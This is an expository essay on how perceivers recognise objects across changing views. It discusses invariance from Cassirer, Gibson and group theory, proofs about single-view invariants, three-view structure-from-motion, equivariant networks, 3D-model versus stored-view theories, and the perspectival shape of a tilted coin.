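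Cassirer's argument is strongest against the idea that perceiving one thing means finding an element that all its appearances share. It gives much less support to his further claim that the same function of the mind produces the invariants of both perception and geometry. Perceptual constancy and geometric invariance might resemble each other for other reasons, and some of the resemblance comes from translation. Cutting notes that in the English version of Cassirer's essay, Katz traces the idea of "invariance" to the psychology of perception, while another translation of the same sentence uses "constancy".

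Cutting also doubts that group theory helps to explain perception. He cites the historian of mathematics E. T. Bell, who complained that people would announce that something formed a group as if that were a discovery. Saying that a block's movements form a group adds little to the observation that the block keeps its shape. Unlike mathematical invariance, perception also has thresholds, and Cassirer himself conceded that it reaches only a "more or less". Approximate sameness does not carry over from step to step. A coin may look the same shape after each one-degree turn but clearly different after sixty of them, so "looks the same" does not sort appearances into separate orbits.

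Another limit is that two new coins from the same mint share all their geometrical invariants, so whether invariance could make a perception about one coin rather than the other is a separate question.

### Gibson's invariants in the light

The American psychologist James J. Gibson (1904–1979) agreed that perception depends on invariants but thought they were already in the light, not formed by the mind. He called the pattern of light reaching a point from all directions the ambient optic array, and held that a moving observer finds features in it that stay the same while everything else changes. *Gibson's Ecological View of Psychology* traces the idea to his interest in how pilots use the flow of the visual scene to judge their height and speed when landing.

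In an unpublished 1969 manuscript, *"Information" in Visual Theory*, Gibson wrote that the information in light "has only to be attended to", which means the viewer does not have to interpret it. On his view, perception is based on the invariants themselves, so his account does without the uninterpreted sensations that caused trouble for Husserl. But in a 1967 passage that Cutting quotes, Gibson wrote only that there is new support for realism if such invariants exist, correspond to lasting properties of the environment, and are the basis of perception.

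Gibson's examples include the cross-ratio and looming, the steady expansion of a patch in the visual field as something approaches. In his seminar notes, *outline of present evidence for a stimulus information theory of the perception*, he also proposed that a continuous transformation of the whole array of light specifies the observer's own movement, while the transformation of a figure with a closed edge specifies the movement of an object. He listed observations of widescreen cinema in support. If he is right, viewers can often tell the two apart without the felt movement that Husserl thought necessary. The sensation of moving in a cinema seat fits Gibson's proposal, but it also shows that the pattern he associated with the observer's own movement can occur when the viewer is sitting still.

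An invariant could be in the light without anyone using it. Cutting reports that when objects are scattered at random, their density in the image increases with distance, yet people are poor at using density to judge depth. When someone moves straight towards a surface, the visual flow spreads from the point they are heading for, but people locate that point only to within about 10 degrees. We therefore need experiments to find out which invariants perceivers use.

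In 1984 the psychologist Roger Shepard, whom Corfield quotes, proposed as a compromise that evolution and learning tune an organism to the invariants that matter to it, so the choice of invariants depends on the perceiver. A wool slipper warms a person's foot, gives a puppy something to chew and feeds a moth larva. Its shape is crucial to the person, less important to the puppy and irrelevant to the larva.

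Shepard also described evidence that sameness of shape is not what makes people see a single object. When two views of an object alternate on a screen slowly enough, people see one object moving rigidly between them. When the views alternate faster, people still see one object, but it seems to bend or deform as it moves. They also see one deforming object when no rigid movement in space could connect the two views. The visual system seems to preserve the object's identity rather than its rigidity. If an object were just what stays invariant under rigid movement, people should no longer see one object in these cases. Someone who holds Cassirer's view can reply that the object is then what stays invariant under a larger group of transformations, which preserve only continuity. But the choice of group then depends on what people already see as one object, so it doesn't explain why they see it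 that way.

### No general invariant in a single view

Looming takes time to observe, whereas a cross-ratio can be measured from a single view. For arbitrary arrangements of points in space, no number measured from a single view both stays the same in every view of one arrangement and distinguishes it from others. Burns, Weiss and Riseman (1993) proved this in *View variation of point-set and line-segment features* for any number of points, under true perspective and two simpler kinds of projection.

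Clemens and Jacobs (1991) reached the same result in *Space and time bounds on indexing 3D models from 2D images*, which studied computer systems that measure features of an image and use them to look up objects in a table. They proved that each object needs a two-dimensional surface of entries in the table, which matches the two numbers needed to specify a viewing direction. If there were an invariant, each object would need only one entry.

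Moses and Ullman's *Limitations of Non Model-Based Recognition Schemes* gives the shortest proof. Suppose that a function f assigns a value to every image and gives the same value to all views of any one object. If two objects share even one view, f must give the same value to all views of both. So if any two objects can be linked by a chain in which each neighbouring pair shares a view, f must give the same value to all views of every object.

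An object with points a₁ to aₙ can be turned into any other object with points b₁ to bₙ by replacing a₁ with b₁, then a₂ with b₂, and so on. Each step moves only one point, so the objects before and after it look identical to a viewer looking along the line through that point's old and new positions. Objects with different numbers of points can be connected too, because a view along the line through two points of an object merges them into a single spot, making it look identical to an object with one point fewer. Such steps connect any two objects, and f is invariant at each step, so it has the same value for every object and cannot distinguish between them.

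A cube gives a one-step example. One object consists of a corner and the three corners next to it, at (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The other consists of the four corners of one face and has (1, 1, 0) in place of (0, 0, 1). The three-dimensional object and the flat one produce the same image when seen along the line joining those two points.

Each link uses one exact line of sight, which a viewer might never occupy, but the result doesn't require f to work from every direction. Moses and Ullman show that f is still constant if it is allowed to fail from about 14 per cent of viewing directions, as long as it fails from similar directions for similar objects. Adding shading doesn't let f distinguish objects either, if f also has to ignore changes in lighting.

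*Extracting Projective Structure from Single Perspective Views of 3D Point Sets* notes that this result has often been misread as ruling out invariants for any three-dimensional structure, and derives some for the corners of polyhedra and for objects with mirror symmetry. Flat objects have invariants too, as the coin's elliptical outlines show. Moses and Ullman worked out exactly how much invariant information a single view of a symmetrical object can contain. Suppose that a face has eyes 6 centimetres apart and mouth corners 5 centimetres apart. The lines joining each pair are parallel, so a turn of 40 degrees shortens both by the same factor, to about 4.6 and 3.8 centimetres, and their ratio is still 1.2. An invariant for all symmetrical objects can use only such ratios, so it can't distinguish two faces that differ only in how far the nose sticks out. Theories that explain recognition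 by an object's parts rely on regularities of this kind.

The proof is compatible with people recognising an object from one view. Moses and Ullman conclude that a general recognition system must depend on which objects it has learned. For example, someone who knows that her pocket contains coins and no oval objects can recognise an elliptical outline as a coin's.

### Three views of four points

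A few views together can determine an object's shape even when no single view can. In 1979 Shimon Ullman published a theorem about four points that do not all lie in one plane. If the distances between the points stay the same, three distinct views determine their arrangement, but cannot distinguish it from its mirror image. The views are parallel projections, like the distant views of the coin, and the viewer does not need to know where they were taken from.

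Counting equations and unknowns shows why this could work. Longuet-Higgins (1991), in *A method of obtaining the relative positions of 4 points from 3 perspective projections*, sets one of the points as the origin. The depths of the other three points in each view give nine unknowns, and the two rotations that connect the views add six. The three images supply 18 equations for these 15 unknowns. With only three points, there are as many equations as unknowns but typically 64 solutions, according to Knill and Ramirez-Herran (2007), in *On Ullman's theorem in computer vision*. The fourth point reduces these to two.

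Huang and Lee (1989) proved in *Motion and structure from orthographic projections* that two views leave infinitely many solutions for an object's shape and motion. A deep object that turned a little and a shallow one that turned a lot can produce the same pair of images, so a third view is needed to determine how far the object turned.

The three extra equations are as important for the problem of unity as the solution is for shape. If four points move independently, their images will almost never satisfy all the equations. Ullman put the probability of a false rigid interpretation at zero, which holds for exact measurements. In *The Interpretation of Structure from Motion* (1976), he used this result to divide a scene into objects by taking the image points four at a time, testing whether each group could be rigid and combining the results. A viewer watching two coins slide in different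 directions would not have to assume beforehand which points belong together. The appearances of one rigid thing thus have an order that those of several things almost always lack.

*Structure from two orthographic views of rigid motion* (Bennett, Hoffman and colleagues, 1989) gives an algorithm that decides whether even two views of four or more points have any rigid interpretation. Most pairs of images fail this test, and a pair that passes still doesn't determine the shape. This supports Cohen's suggestion that two appearances can count as appearances of one thing before anyone has worked out its shape.

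But to start the calculation, someone must already know which dot in the second image matches which dot in the first, and that is a judgement of sameness too, though about dots instead of coins. Like Poincaré's corrections, the test also groups together two coins glued to a tray and rejects a walking cat.

The theorem does not apply to an ideally flat coin turning about one vertical axis. Seen from above, such a coin is a line, and Knill and Ramirez-Herran show that points on a line remain ambiguous however many views are taken. If the coin turns from 60 degrees to face-on and beyond, a wider oval that turned partly towards the viewer and then back would produce exactly the same outlines. Felt movement can settle this case, because a viewer who knows that she has walked steadily round a stationary thing can rule out the oval that changed direction. For most solid things, however, the images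 determine the shape without any information about the viewer's movement, so Husserl's kinaesthesis is less necessary for seeing shape than he thought.

The mirror-image ambiguity is familiar from wire drawings of a cube, which seem to flip between two orientations. Longuet-Higgins showed that true perspective can resolve it, because the wrong choice makes the object seem to deform as the view changes. In a simulation, his method picked the right alternative when the viewpoint was seven to nine times as far from the points as they were from one another. At ten times, errors in the third decimal place spoiled the result. A run with the points close to a single plane failed altogether.

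Together, the two results make precise the claim that we are given objects through series of appearances. An arbitrary object has no distinguishing mark that recurs in every view, so a perceiver could not find the object by looking for what its views have in common. But the relations among three views can be enough to fix the arrangement of its points. Cassirer made a similar point about concepts in 1910, when he said that the rule of a series is not one of its members. The results cover less than Husserl meant by an object, because three views settle only where four points are, and he thought there is always more of a thing to see.

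### Why views do not form an orbit

A transformation of images must assign exactly one image to each image. Walking round a thing doesn't do this. A tilted disc and an oval seen face-on can have the same outline, but after the viewer walks 30 degrees round each, the outlines differ. No function that takes only the first image as input could produce both results, so a thing's appearances are not an orbit of images with walking as the group.

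Occlusion, the hiding of one surface by another, makes the problem worse. An ordinary coin and a trick coin with two heads look the same from the heads side. From the other side, one shows a tail and the other a second head, so the first view does not determine the second. Walking back to the heads side restores the first view only because the coin was there all along. Ullman's theorem also requires all its points to be visible in all three views.

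Corfield's suggestion works for the scene, meaning the coin and the viewer's position together, because the group acts on scenes. It does not work for the impressions. If π(s) is the image that a scene s produces, the group could act on images only if π(s) = π(s′) always implied π(g·s) = π(g·s′), meaning that two scenes with the same image would still share an image after any transformation g. The disc and the oval break that rule, and so do the ordinary coin and the trick coin. An object's appearances are therefore images of an orbit of scenes, not an orbit themselves. Different orbits never overlap, but different objects' sets of views do, and the proof by Moses and Ullman is a chain of such overlaps.

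Turning the eye without changing its position is the exception. Under Petitot's rule, a 20-degree turn moves a point at angle x to x − 20 whatever is in view, so eye turns do act on images, except for what enters or leaves at the edge of the field. If the field covered every direction, as Gibson's ambient array does, eye turns would form a group without qualification.

### Equivariant networks

Designers of artificial neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting numerical weights, build some of these symmetries into the networks. The most common case is the convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every place in an image. For example, suppose a ring of eight light sensors reads 0, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0. A filter that subtracts from each reading the one to its left gives 0, 0, 5, 0, −5, 0, 0, 0. If the bright patch moves two places to the right, the result does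 too, so the filter is equivariant. The largest value in the result is 5 in both cases, so that value is invariant.

The same construction works for other groups. A group convolution compares an image f with a filter ψ that each transformation g has moved to a new position or orientation:

(f ⋆ ψ)(g) = Σₓ f(x) ψ(g⁻¹·x)

If a transformation h moves the whole image, the response at g moves to hg. With quarter turns as the group, a network can respond to a letter lying on its side just as it does to an upright one, without training on sideways letters. Taking the largest response over all g makes the output invariant. This can discard too much, since a network invariant under half turns gives a 6 and a 9 the same output. An equivariant layer keeps the difference, which is one reason to leave the invariant step until last or omit it.

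Some networks receive the positions of points in space instead of an image, and rigid movements do act on these. The distances between the points are invariant, and an arrow from one point to another is equivariant. Distances alone can't distinguish a left glove from a right one, and Ullman's theorem leaves the same ambiguity.

Photographs of solid things are harder, because turning the thing in depth doesn't act on its images. A network can instead turn each image into an internal code, E, and learn a rule, ρ(g), for changing the code when the viewpoint changes:

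E(image after g) = ρ(g) E(image)

If E receives only one image, it gives the disc and the oval the same code when their outlines match. The rule then predicts the same code for both after the walk, although their outlines now differ. To avoid this, the network must either combine several views or rely on what it has learned about the things it usually encounters.

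## Three-dimensional models and stored views

A single view can't establish the shape of an arbitrary object, so anyone who recognises a thing at a glance must use more than the image itself. In the classic account, from the 1860s, the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz (1821–1894) proposed that sensations are signs of their causes, and that perceivers make "unconscious inferences" from these signs to whatever usually produces them. For example, if someone presses gently on the outer corner of a closed eye, she sees a patch of light near her nose. Her finger has stimulated a part of the retina that light normally reaches only from the nose side, so she sees the light there. She goes on seeing it even though she knows about the finger, so the inference is not deliberate reasoning.

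Brentano also regarded what appears to us as a sign of real causes, but he concluded that we don't perceive those causes. Helmholtz thought that people come to perceive objects only by arriving at a likely cause of their sensations, and that they learn to do this largely by moving about and noticing how their sensations change.

Helmholtz's proposal leaves open what a perceiver has to remember to make the inference. From the 1970s, researchers who wanted to build machines that recognise objects gave two main answers: that memory holds an object-centred, three-dimensional description of each thing, or that it holds a small number of views of it.

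### From an image to an object's own axes

The best-known account of the first kind is Marr and Nishihara's *Representation and Recognition of the Spatial Organization of Three Dimensional Shapes* (1977), published as an article in 1978. They asked what a description of a shape must be like to be useful for recognition. A system must be able to compute it from an image, it must be the same whenever the shape is the same, and it must capture both broad similarities and fine differences. A viewer-centred description fails the second requirement. Any theory that relies on such descriptions, they argued, must treat different views of a thing almost as different things, and so needs a large memory. Such descriptions might be enough for a squirrel, which has to tell trees from other things but needn't identify particular trees. Using them to tell a left hand from a right one would probably require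 a separate rule for each of the hand's many appearances.

In their account, processing starts with changes of brightness in the image. From these, and from cues such as shading, texture and the difference between the two eyes' images, the system estimates how far away each visible patch of surface is and which way it slopes. These estimates form a map with thousands of entries, all relative to the viewer, which Marr later called the 2½-D sketch. The map does not yet group the patches into parts such as an arm or a leg.

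Marr and Nishihara looked for axes to find the parts. They limited the theory to shapes built from generalized cones. A generalized cone is the surface that a cross-section sweeps out when it moves along an axis, keeping its shape while its size changes smoothly. Sausages and horses' legs roughly fit this description. A computer program found the axes of a toy donkey from its outline alone. It smoothed the outline, divided it into convex and concave stretches, cut the figure at deep concavities and drew a line through each piece. The program had no information about donkeys and assumed only that the object consisted of generalized cones.

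The system then converts the viewer's coordinates into the object's. One axis, such as the one along an animal's trunk, serves as the principal axis, and six numbers relate each of the other axes to it. Three give the place where the part begins, two give its direction and one gives its relative length. Suppose a toy horse has a trunk 10 centimetres long and legs 5 centimetres long, at right angles to the trunk. If the horse turns 60 degrees away from a side view, the trunk's apparent length shrinks to 5 centimetres and the legs look as long as the trunk. A system that has estimated the turn can divide the trunk's apparent length by cos 60° to recover the 10 centimetres. In the object's coordinates, the legs are half as long as the trunk and at 90 degrees to it before and after the turn.

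Each part can also have its own model. A model of a person might have one stick for the whole arm, while a separate model divides the arm into smaller sticks. The models therefore represent a finger's position relative to the next finger separately from its position relative to the nose.

To recognise the object, the system compares its description with a catalogue that runs from the general to the specific. A plain cylinder is at the top, with limbs, quadrupeds, bipeds and birds below it, and horses, cows and giraffes below the quadrupeds. The system goes down only as far as its information allows. It can then use the model it has selected to interpret the image more accurately. In one example, the known angles between an animal's trunk and two of its other parts imply that the trunk points about 67 degrees out of the image plane, either towards the viewer or away.

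This theory is attractive because one stored description would serve for every view, including views the perceiver has never had. Marr and Nishihara found some support in patients with damage to the right parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain. These patients could usually recognise a bucket from the side but not from above, and denied that it was a bucket even when told. Since both views are common, unfamiliarity doesn't easily explain the difference. Marr and Nishihara suggested that the patients couldn't find the bucket's main axis when it pointed straight at them. This is plausible, but depth would also be harder to infer from above, and the finding doesn't establish that healthy people store only one description of a bucket.

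The theory has difficulty with things that lack obvious axes. A door has four candidate axes, including its hinge, and a crumpled newspaper has too many to list. A coin is also difficult because its axis of symmetry runs through its thickness, its shortest dimension. Marr and Nishihara mentioned axes of symmetry but worked out the theory only for axes of elongation.

### Geons

Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, kept the idea of parts but dropped most of the measurement. People can name an object from a picture shown for a tenth of a second, yet they are slow and inaccurate at judging how long or how curved a line is. He therefore looked for properties of edges that a viewer can detect without measuring.

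He chose five properties of edges: whether they are straight, curved, symmetrical or parallel, and whether they end at a common point. He called these properties nonaccidental because only an unlikely viewpoint would produce them in the image if the object lacked them. A curved wire, for example, looks straight only from a few exact positions. So when the visual system finds a straight line in the image, it infers a straight edge in the world, which is a small-scale version of Helmholtz's inference. The psychologist Adelbert Ames exploited such inferences by arranging disconnected pieces that look like a chair when seen through a peephole.

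Biederman's parts, which he called geons, are simple volumes such as bricks, cylinders, wedges and cones. Four features define them.

| Feature | Possible values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Edges of the cross-section | Straight, curved | 2 |
| Symmetry of the cross-section | Under reflection and quarter turns, under reflection only, none | 3 |
| Size of the cross-section along the axis | Constant, expanding, expanding and then contracting | 3 |
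| Axis | Straight, curved | 2 |

The choices combine to give 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 geons. A viewer can tell a brick from a cylinder by the edges and corners. From most positions, a brick has groups of three parallel edges and an inner corner where three edges meet in a Y. A cylinder has two parallel edges, curved ends, and no such corner.

A viewer first divides the object where its outline turns sharply inwards, then identifies a geon for each piece and how the pieces fit together. A curved handle on the side of a cylinder makes a cup, and the same handle across the top makes a pail. Biederman compared geons to the 44 or so speech sounds that make up all English words. He claimed that people can usually recognize an object quickly from two or three geons in the right arrangement, even if other objects hide part of it.

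Bricks and cylinders aren't arbitrary sets of points, so the theory can use properties that would fail in general. The theory works much better for identifying kinds of things than for recovering their exact shapes. For example, none of the five properties distinguishes a tilted disc from a face-on oval with the same outline.

Biederman didn't insist that recognition requires a three-dimensional model, though people often class him with Marr and Nishihara. Since the edges in the image are enough to identify each geon, he thought recognition might rely on the image features themselves, in certain relationships. In *Psychophysical Analyses of Perceptual Representations*, he later reported evidence from priming, in which seeing a picture makes a later response to a related picture easier. Moving the picture to another part of the retina or changing its size did not reduce the priming. He concluded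 from the experiments that the memory people use in recognition specifies an arrangement of geons, not the edges in the image or a model of the whole object.

### Recognition from remembered views

In 1990, Tomaso Poggio and Shimon Edelman described a network that learns to recognise an object from a few of its views, without building a three-dimensional model. Bricolo, Poggio and Logothetis argue that view-based models are biologically attractive because learning is simpler and more natural. The learner only has to store the views it has seen, whereas a system that uses three-dimensional models must first work out each object's shape.

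Logothetis, Vetter and colleagues (1994), in *View-based Models of 3D Object Recognition and Class-specific Invariances*, explain how the network works. It turns an image into a list of numbers, x, such as the positions of an object's corners. Each unit in the network stores one remembered view, tᵢ, in the same form. The unit responds most strongly when the new image matches its stored view and less strongly as the difference between them grows. The network multiplies each response by a weight, cᵢ, and adds up the results:

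f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ exp(−‖x − tᵢ‖² ÷ 2σ²)

Here ‖x − tᵢ‖ is the distance between the two lists of numbers, and σ determines how quickly a unit's response falls as that distance grows. Mathematicians call each exponential term a radial basis function, because its value depends only on the distance from a centre. If f(x) is above some threshold, the network classifies the image as a view of the object.

In a toy example, an object with two marks turns about a vertical axis. Mark A starts one unit to the right of the axis, and mark B starts one unit from it in depth. After a turn of θ degrees, their horizontal positions in a distant view are cos θ and sin θ. The network stores the views at 0 and 60 degrees, and σ is 0.5. Weights of about 0.88 make the output 1 for both stored views.

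| Turn | Positions of A and B | Output f |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (stored) | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.87, 0.50 | 1.03 |
| 60° (stored) | 0.50, 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 90° | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 120° | −0.50, 0.87 | 0.12 |

The network interpolates between stored views much better than it extrapolates beyond them. Halfway between the stored views, both units respond fairly strongly, so the sum stays high. At 120 degrees, the image is far from both stored views and the output falls sharply.

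Logothetis and colleagues illustrate the method with an object like a bent paperclip. Their network stored four views, and each unit responded to a broad range of views around its own stored view. The units responded much less, on average, to 300 similar paperclips. The combined output stayed nearly constant as the target turned, although each unit's response depended heavily on viewpoint. A system can therefore produce nearly the same output for all views of an object without containing an object-centred description.

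Ullman and Basri (1991), in *Recognition by Linear Combinations of Models*, proved that views can also be combined exactly. If a point on an object is at horizontal position x and depth z, its horizontal position after a turn of θ is x cos θ + z sin θ. Suppose that the stored views are at 0 and α degrees, and that a point's positions in them are x₁ and x₂. Its position in the new view is then

x₃ = a x₁ + b x₂, where a = sin(α − θ) ÷ sin α and b = sin θ ÷ sin α

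The numbers a and b are the same for every point on the object. In the toy example, a turn of 120 degrees gives a = −1 and b = 1, so the new view is the second stored view minus the first. This gives (−0.50, 0.87), which is exactly the right image, although the network's output for that image was only 0.12.

With two marks and two stored views, some a and b would fit almost any image, so a real test requires a third mark. Suppose mark C is one unit to the right and one unit in depth. Its positions in the stored views are 1.00 and 1.37, so in the new view it should be at 0.37. If it is anywhere else, the image isn't a view of this object. a and b must also satisfy a² + b² + 2ab cos α = 1, which rules out an object that has stretched instead of turning.

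Ullman and Basri's method needs three stored views to handle rotation in any direction, or two if each new coordinate can be calculated from both horizontal and vertical positions. Like Ullman's theorem, it requires distant views that all show the same points, already matched from view to view. The front and back of an object show different points, so they need separate sets of views.

Two or three views can replace a three-dimensional model because together they contain most of the same information. Logothetis and colleagues say that the contrast between view-based and object-centred models therefore makes little sense from an information-processing perspective. But the two kinds of system store that information differently, so we can still expect them to differ in which views they recognize easily.

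### The time it takes to turn a shape

In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) gave eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing showed ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. Half the pairs showed the same shape in orientations 0 to 180 degrees apart, and the other half showed a shape and its mirror image. The adults pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different", and were right about 97 per cent of the time.

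In Shepard and Metzler's experiment, the time people took to answer "same" correctly rose in a straight line with the angle between the two shapes, from about 1 second at 0 degrees to between 4 and 6 seconds at 180, depending on the person. Shepard and Metzler estimated a rate of roughly 60 degrees per second. Turns in depth took no longer than turns in the plane of the picture, although only turns in depth change the drawing's shape. All eight people said they had imagined rotating one object until it lined up with the other.

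The equal times suggest that people were working with solid shapes rather than flat patterns. But if each drawing had given them a complete description in the object's own axes, they could have compared the two descriptions directly, and the angle shouldn't have mattered. A defender of object-centred models can answer that the task was unusual because it required people to tell shapes from their mirror images, and left and right may be hard to define without reference to one's own body. Bülthoff, Edelman and Tarr favour stored views, but in *How are three-dimensional objects represented in the brain?* (1994) they accept that mirror-image tasks may not be typical of recognition for this reason.

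Response times that rise with angle needn't come from mental rotation. In *A self-organizing multiple-view representation of 3D objects*, Edelman and Weinshall (1989) built a two-layer network that stores views and links them to one another but cannot rotate them. They compared it with people learning to recognise bent wires, who at first took longer the further a view was from their best one. This effect faded with practice, and the network behaved in a broadly similar way. However, the network modelled recognition, while Shepard and Metzler's participants were comparing two drawings, so it doesn't refute their reports that they rotated the objects mentally.

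### Tests with unfamiliar objects

Practice makes the theories hard to tell apart, because someone who recognises a familiar object equally fast from all sides may have either one object-centred model or a large collection of views. Bülthoff and colleagues describe how Michael Tarr and Steven Pinker separated these possibilities. People learned to name a few new objects from a single viewpoint and then practised with selected other viewpoints. At first they were slower for views further from the original, but after a lot of practice they were about equally fast for all the practised views. When the experimenters then introduced new viewpoints without warning, response times and errors rose again with the distance from the nearest practised view. People with a single model should have been able to use it for the new views too.

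Heinrich Bülthoff and Edelman tested more specific predictions with computer-generated bent wires. People saw a target wire from two directions 75 degrees apart, with the view swinging back and forth by 15 degrees around each direction. They then judged whether each still image showed the target or a similar wire. Some test views lay between the two training directions, some beyond them on the same circle, and some on a circle at right angles to it. The experimenters repeated the procedure with the training views arranged vertically.

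| Test views | Errors after horizontal training | Errors after vertical training |
|---|---|---|
| Between the training views | 9.4% | 17.9% |
| Beyond them on the same circle | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| On the circle at right angles | 26.9% | 21.7% |

An object-centred model predicts roughly the same error rate for all views, provided that the viewer can find the object's axes. The basic method of linear combinations predicts equally good performance between and beyond the training views, because it extrapolates exactly. People made about twice as many errors beyond the training views as between them, and the toy network produces the same pattern.

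After vertical training, the order of difficulty changed, and the network could match the new order only after the researchers weighted horizontal and vertical differences differently. That adjustment is reasonable, since people turn things around on the ground far more often than they tip them over, but it was not a prediction. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against treating all views equally than for this particular network.

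Bülthoff and colleagues tested whether people did badly because they lacked information about depth by giving each eye its own image. In one experiment on new views, this reduced the mean error rate from 14.0 to 8.1 per cent, but errors still increased with distance from the familiar views. In another experiment, people made many errors with wires rotated in depth but very few with wires that the experimenters had stretched or sheared in depth. Someone who remembered an object's rigid three-dimensional shape should reject a stretched version and accept a rotated one, so people seem to have relied more on how much the flat image had changed.

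### Objects with distinct parts

In 1993, Biederman and Peter Gerhardstein replied that results like these depend on the choice of objects. Bent wires all have the same kind of part, joined at different angles, so a description by geons hardly distinguishes them. Biederman and Gerhardstein set three conditions for recognising an object from a new viewpoint without practice. The object must divide into geons, its arrangement of geons must differ from those of the other objects in the task, and the old and new views must show the same arrangement. In their experiments, familiar objects and unfamiliar ones made of distinctive parts met these conditions, and turning them in depth had little effect on recognition.

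Research reviewed by Bülthoff and colleagues suggests that an object's structure also matters. Irvin Rock and Joseph DiVita found that people could only guess when a bent wire had turned just 40 degrees or so from a familiar orientation. Martha Farah and colleagues filled in such wires with a smooth clay surface, making them look like potato crisps, and people recognised these much more accurately after similar turns. However, the clay surfaces don't obviously divide into geons, so the result is better evidence that wires are unusually hard to recognise than that geons explain the difference.

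Bülthoff and colleagues also object to Biederman and Gerhardstein that when an experiment uses only a few objects, one distinctive feature may be enough to identify each. Someone who has to find the one object with a cone on top can look for the cone and ignore the rest. This could make performance independent of viewpoint in the laboratory, even if the same feature would not be enough to identify the object among the thousands in the world. With familiar objects, performance could also be independent of viewpoint because people have stored so many views that one is always close to the current view.

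The two theories still differ over how recognition should fail: on Biederman's account it should get worse abruptly when a turn hides one part or reveals another, whereas on a view-based account it should get worse gradually, even while the same parts remain visible. In Tarr's experiments, recognition got gradually worse at new viewpoints, but his objects were deliberately similar to one another. People also name everyday objects faster from some angles than from others, and Bülthoff and colleagues report that naming times rise steadily as the view departs from the best one. This favours the view-based account even for naming kinds of things, where geons should have the advantage, though people made very few errors in those experiments.

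### Neurons that respond to views

Monkeys have similar trouble with new viewpoints. Logothetis, Pauls and Poggio (1994), in *Viewer-Centered Object Recognition in Monkeys*, trained monkeys to recognise computer-generated objects from one view and found that recognition got worse as the objects turned away from it. Training on three views 120 degrees apart often enabled the monkeys to recognise an object at any rotation about the same axis. A network that interpolates between a few stored views would behave the same way.

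The same researchers then recorded from single neurons in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, an area on the underside of the brain important for recognising objects. In results they published in 1995, some neurons responded most to one view of a bent wire and less and less as the wire turned away from that view. A very small number responded to one wire from every tested angle. The first group resembles the units of Poggio and Edelman's network, and the second resembles its output. Neurons in this area can also tolerate changes of position and size while remaining selective for complex shapes, as Riesenhuber and Poggio point out in *Just One View*, so tolerance to one kind of change doesn't imply tolerance to another.

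The clearest progression from view-specific to view-tolerant responses is found with faces. A monkey's temporal lobe contains several small areas whose neurons respond much more to faces than to other objects. Winrich Freiwald and Doris Tsao reported in 2010 that neurons in the middle areas were mostly selective for the direction of the head. Further forward, many neurons responded similarly to mirror-image views, such as a left and a right profile. Further forward still, neurons responded selectively to particular individuals across most views.

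We would expect this order if the brain builds tolerance to viewpoint step by step from responses to particular views. It doesn't rule out an object-centred description at the end of the process, because a neuron that responds to one individual from any side could belong to either kind of system. The recordings show which images the neuron responds to, but not how the brain describes the face's shape. Faces are also a special case, since they all have the same parts in nearly the same arrangement and monkeys see many of them.

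### What remains of the dispute

The three-dimensional-model and stored-view accounts have moved closer together. According to Bülthoff and colleagues, later versions of Biederman's theory allow an object several geon descriptions, each covering the range of views in which the same parts are visible. Logothetis and colleagues expect a biological network to contain a range of units, from those that respond to one view to those that respond to all views. View-invariant units would be most useful for recognising familiar kinds of things, and view-specific units for telling similar unfamiliar things apart. Logothetis and colleagues also propose that people can recognise a new face from a single view because they have learned from other faces how faces change as they turn.

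The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vision* (2010) finds limits in all the pure accounts. Simple matching to stored views doesn't explain how people recognise a view unlike any they remember. Accounts based on an object's parts face the problem that many objects have no natural division into parts, and many others divide in the same way as different kinds of object. Mixed accounts, in which separate systems work side by side, look more promising but still have to explain how the systems combine their results. More recent evidence comes from networks trained on many viewpoints.

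The experiments provide the strongest evidence against the idea that people recognise everything using a single object-centred model. They also provide good evidence that people use stored views to tell similar objects apart. The geon account remains a serious candidate for how people recognise kinds of things with distinctive parts, because it and the stored-view account predict much the same results for familiar objects.

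Poggio and Edelman's network stores views, but unlike Husserl's horizon, with its ordered series of anticipated views, it does not predict views. It takes in an image and outputs a number, and because it adds up its units' responses, the order of the views makes no difference. Ullman and Basri's equations are closer to Husserl's account because, given two views and the angle of a turn, they yield the image that the turn should produce, much as Husserl paired each "if" of movement with a "then" of appearance.

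Marr and Nishihara's model can do this as well, since it includes a step that calculates how an object's parts would look from a given direction. It can also use its catalogue to describe the far side of an object that the viewer has never walked round. If the model has identified the object only as a quadruped, it predicts hind legs but leaves their exact length and angle open. This fits well with Husserl's idea that the hidden side is only partly indeterminate. The horizon therefore doesn't clearly favour either position, because it requires some way of getting from a movement to an expected view, and both a three-dimensional model and a suitable combination of stored views can provide one.

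Neither position explains how the perceiver knows which views to put together. Edelman and Weinshall's network links the views it receives during training, which resembles Husserl's continuous passage from one view to the next. But the experimenters trained it on sequences of views they already knew showed the same object.

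## Whether a tilted coin looks elliptical

Theories of horizons, of movement and of stored views all assume that a coin looks different from different places. Some philosophers dispute the usual description of that difference, arguing that a tilted coin looks round and tilted, not elliptical at all. If they are right, the ellipse is part of the geometry of the light but not of anyone's experience, and a theory of how people get from elliptical appearances to a round coin would be explaining a process that doesn't occur.

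### Sense-data, relations and plain roundness

A traditional argument concludes that someone looking at a tilted coin is aware of a private object. It assumes what philosophers call the Phenomenal Principle, which Howard Robinson stated in 1994: whenever something appears to have a sensible quality, the perceiver is aware of something that really has it. The coin looks elliptical, so the viewer must be aware of something elliptical. The coin is not elliptical, so she must be aware of something else, which Russell and Moore called a sense-datum. Cheng, Lin and Wu call this move the "sense-datum inference" in *Perspectival Shapes Are Viewpoint-Dependent Relational Properties*.

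Beliefs don't follow any such rule. Someone can believe there is a burglar downstairs when the house is empty, and perhaps a coin can likewise look elliptical when nothing elliptical is there. But then the coin would look to have a shape it lacks. Tilting it would produce an illusion, but tilted coins hardly ever fool anyone.

Alva Noë and Susanna Schellenberg explain the elliptical look without positing an elliptical sense-datum or calling the look an illusion. On their view, the coin is round and also really has an elliptical perspectival shape relative to the place from which someone sees it. This is the flat shape that would just cover the coin from that place, such as a paper ellipse held up in front of one eye.

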